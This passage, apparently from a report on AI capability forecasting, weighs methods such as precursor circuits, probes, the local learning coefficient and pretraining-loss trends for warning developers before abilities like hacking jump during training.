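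Measured warning times vary widely. In Howe's analysis of the Pythia models, the previous-token head was already strong one checkpoint before copying became good. This warning is useful, but a developer who tested at every 4-fold increase would have had only an even chance of testing in time to see it. In Lin and Wang's odd-and-even task, the restricted loss moved only about 50 epochs before the ordinary loss on unseen examples. Restarts with altered weight decay revealed a change about 4,600 epochs before the network generalised, but this method required thousands of restarts.

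A precursor can also form without the ability it usually precedes. The previous-token head formed this way in one of Howe's artificial languages, where it was useful for something else, and an alarm based on it would have been a false alarm in all ten runs. A precursor gives a weaker warning the more uses it has, so debugging skill would be a weak warning of hacking because it has many other uses.

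A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a network's internal activity. Probes can also give false alarms. According to the review, a probe may succeed because it has learned the task from its own training examples, or because it has found information that the network never uses. Researchers check for the first problem by giving the probe a control task with random labels, and for the second by altering the internal activity to see whether the network's behaviour changes. Running probes on every checkpoint takes little compute, but researchers have to choose which properties to probe for.

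Some measures don't require that choice. *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracked the local learning coefficient, which roughly measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights around their current values. The coefficient is low when the weights can move in many directions with little effect on the loss. The paper used plateaus in the coefficient to divide the training of small transformers into stages, and most of the stages matched recognisable changes, such as the formation of the two heads needed for copying. A developer can use this method to detect that the network is reorganising, but not to predict which capabilities it is about to gain.

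Kangaslahti and colleagues' method for finding hidden breakthroughs also needs no list of skills, but in its published form it works only after training ends. It locates the start of a breakthrough by comparing the change in loss over the next stretch of training with the change over the previous one, so the next stretch must already have happened. It also discards directions along which the loss rose between the first checkpoint and the last, which requires the final checkpoint. A version that ran during training would lack that filter and would probably flag more temporary fluctuations. A person would still have to look at the affected examples and work out what they have in common.

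### Whether aggregate trends are enough

Unlike these other methods, tracking pretraining loss takes no extra effort. The loss is available at every step, and nobody has to decide in advance which ability to look for. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that strict scoring creates many apparent jumps, and the review reports research in which pretraining loss predicted abilities better than the number of weights did. Mythos Preview, the most discussed jump of 2026, was about seven months ahead of Epoch AI's trend, which a developer with a reasonable margin could have absorbed. On this view, a few smooth indices and a cautious extrapolation are enough. OpenAI does not go that far. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, the company wants to use this kind of measure alongside other tests.

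The argument is weak because a smooth average can hide sudden changes in individual abilities. Capability thresholds apply to particular abilities, and nobody knew in advance at what level of loss hacking ability would jump. The loss also doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which can raise a score from 2.5% to above 60% within 500 steps. A developer can tolerate a seven-month surprise only if its margin is larger than that, and current frameworks don't state a margin.

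Aggregate measures are better suited to deciding when to test. By METR's estimates, OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by 0.011 every six months before the trend changed in February 2026, and it now falls by 0.078 in the same time, nearly as much as the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A developer that tested after every fall of 0.01, rather than every six months, would have gone from testing every five and a half months to testing every 23 days. If the change in trend was only an artefact, the developer would have lost only the money spent on the extra tests. Pretraining loss is no guide during reinforcement learning, so the developer would have to schedule those tests by the number of training steps or the average reward.
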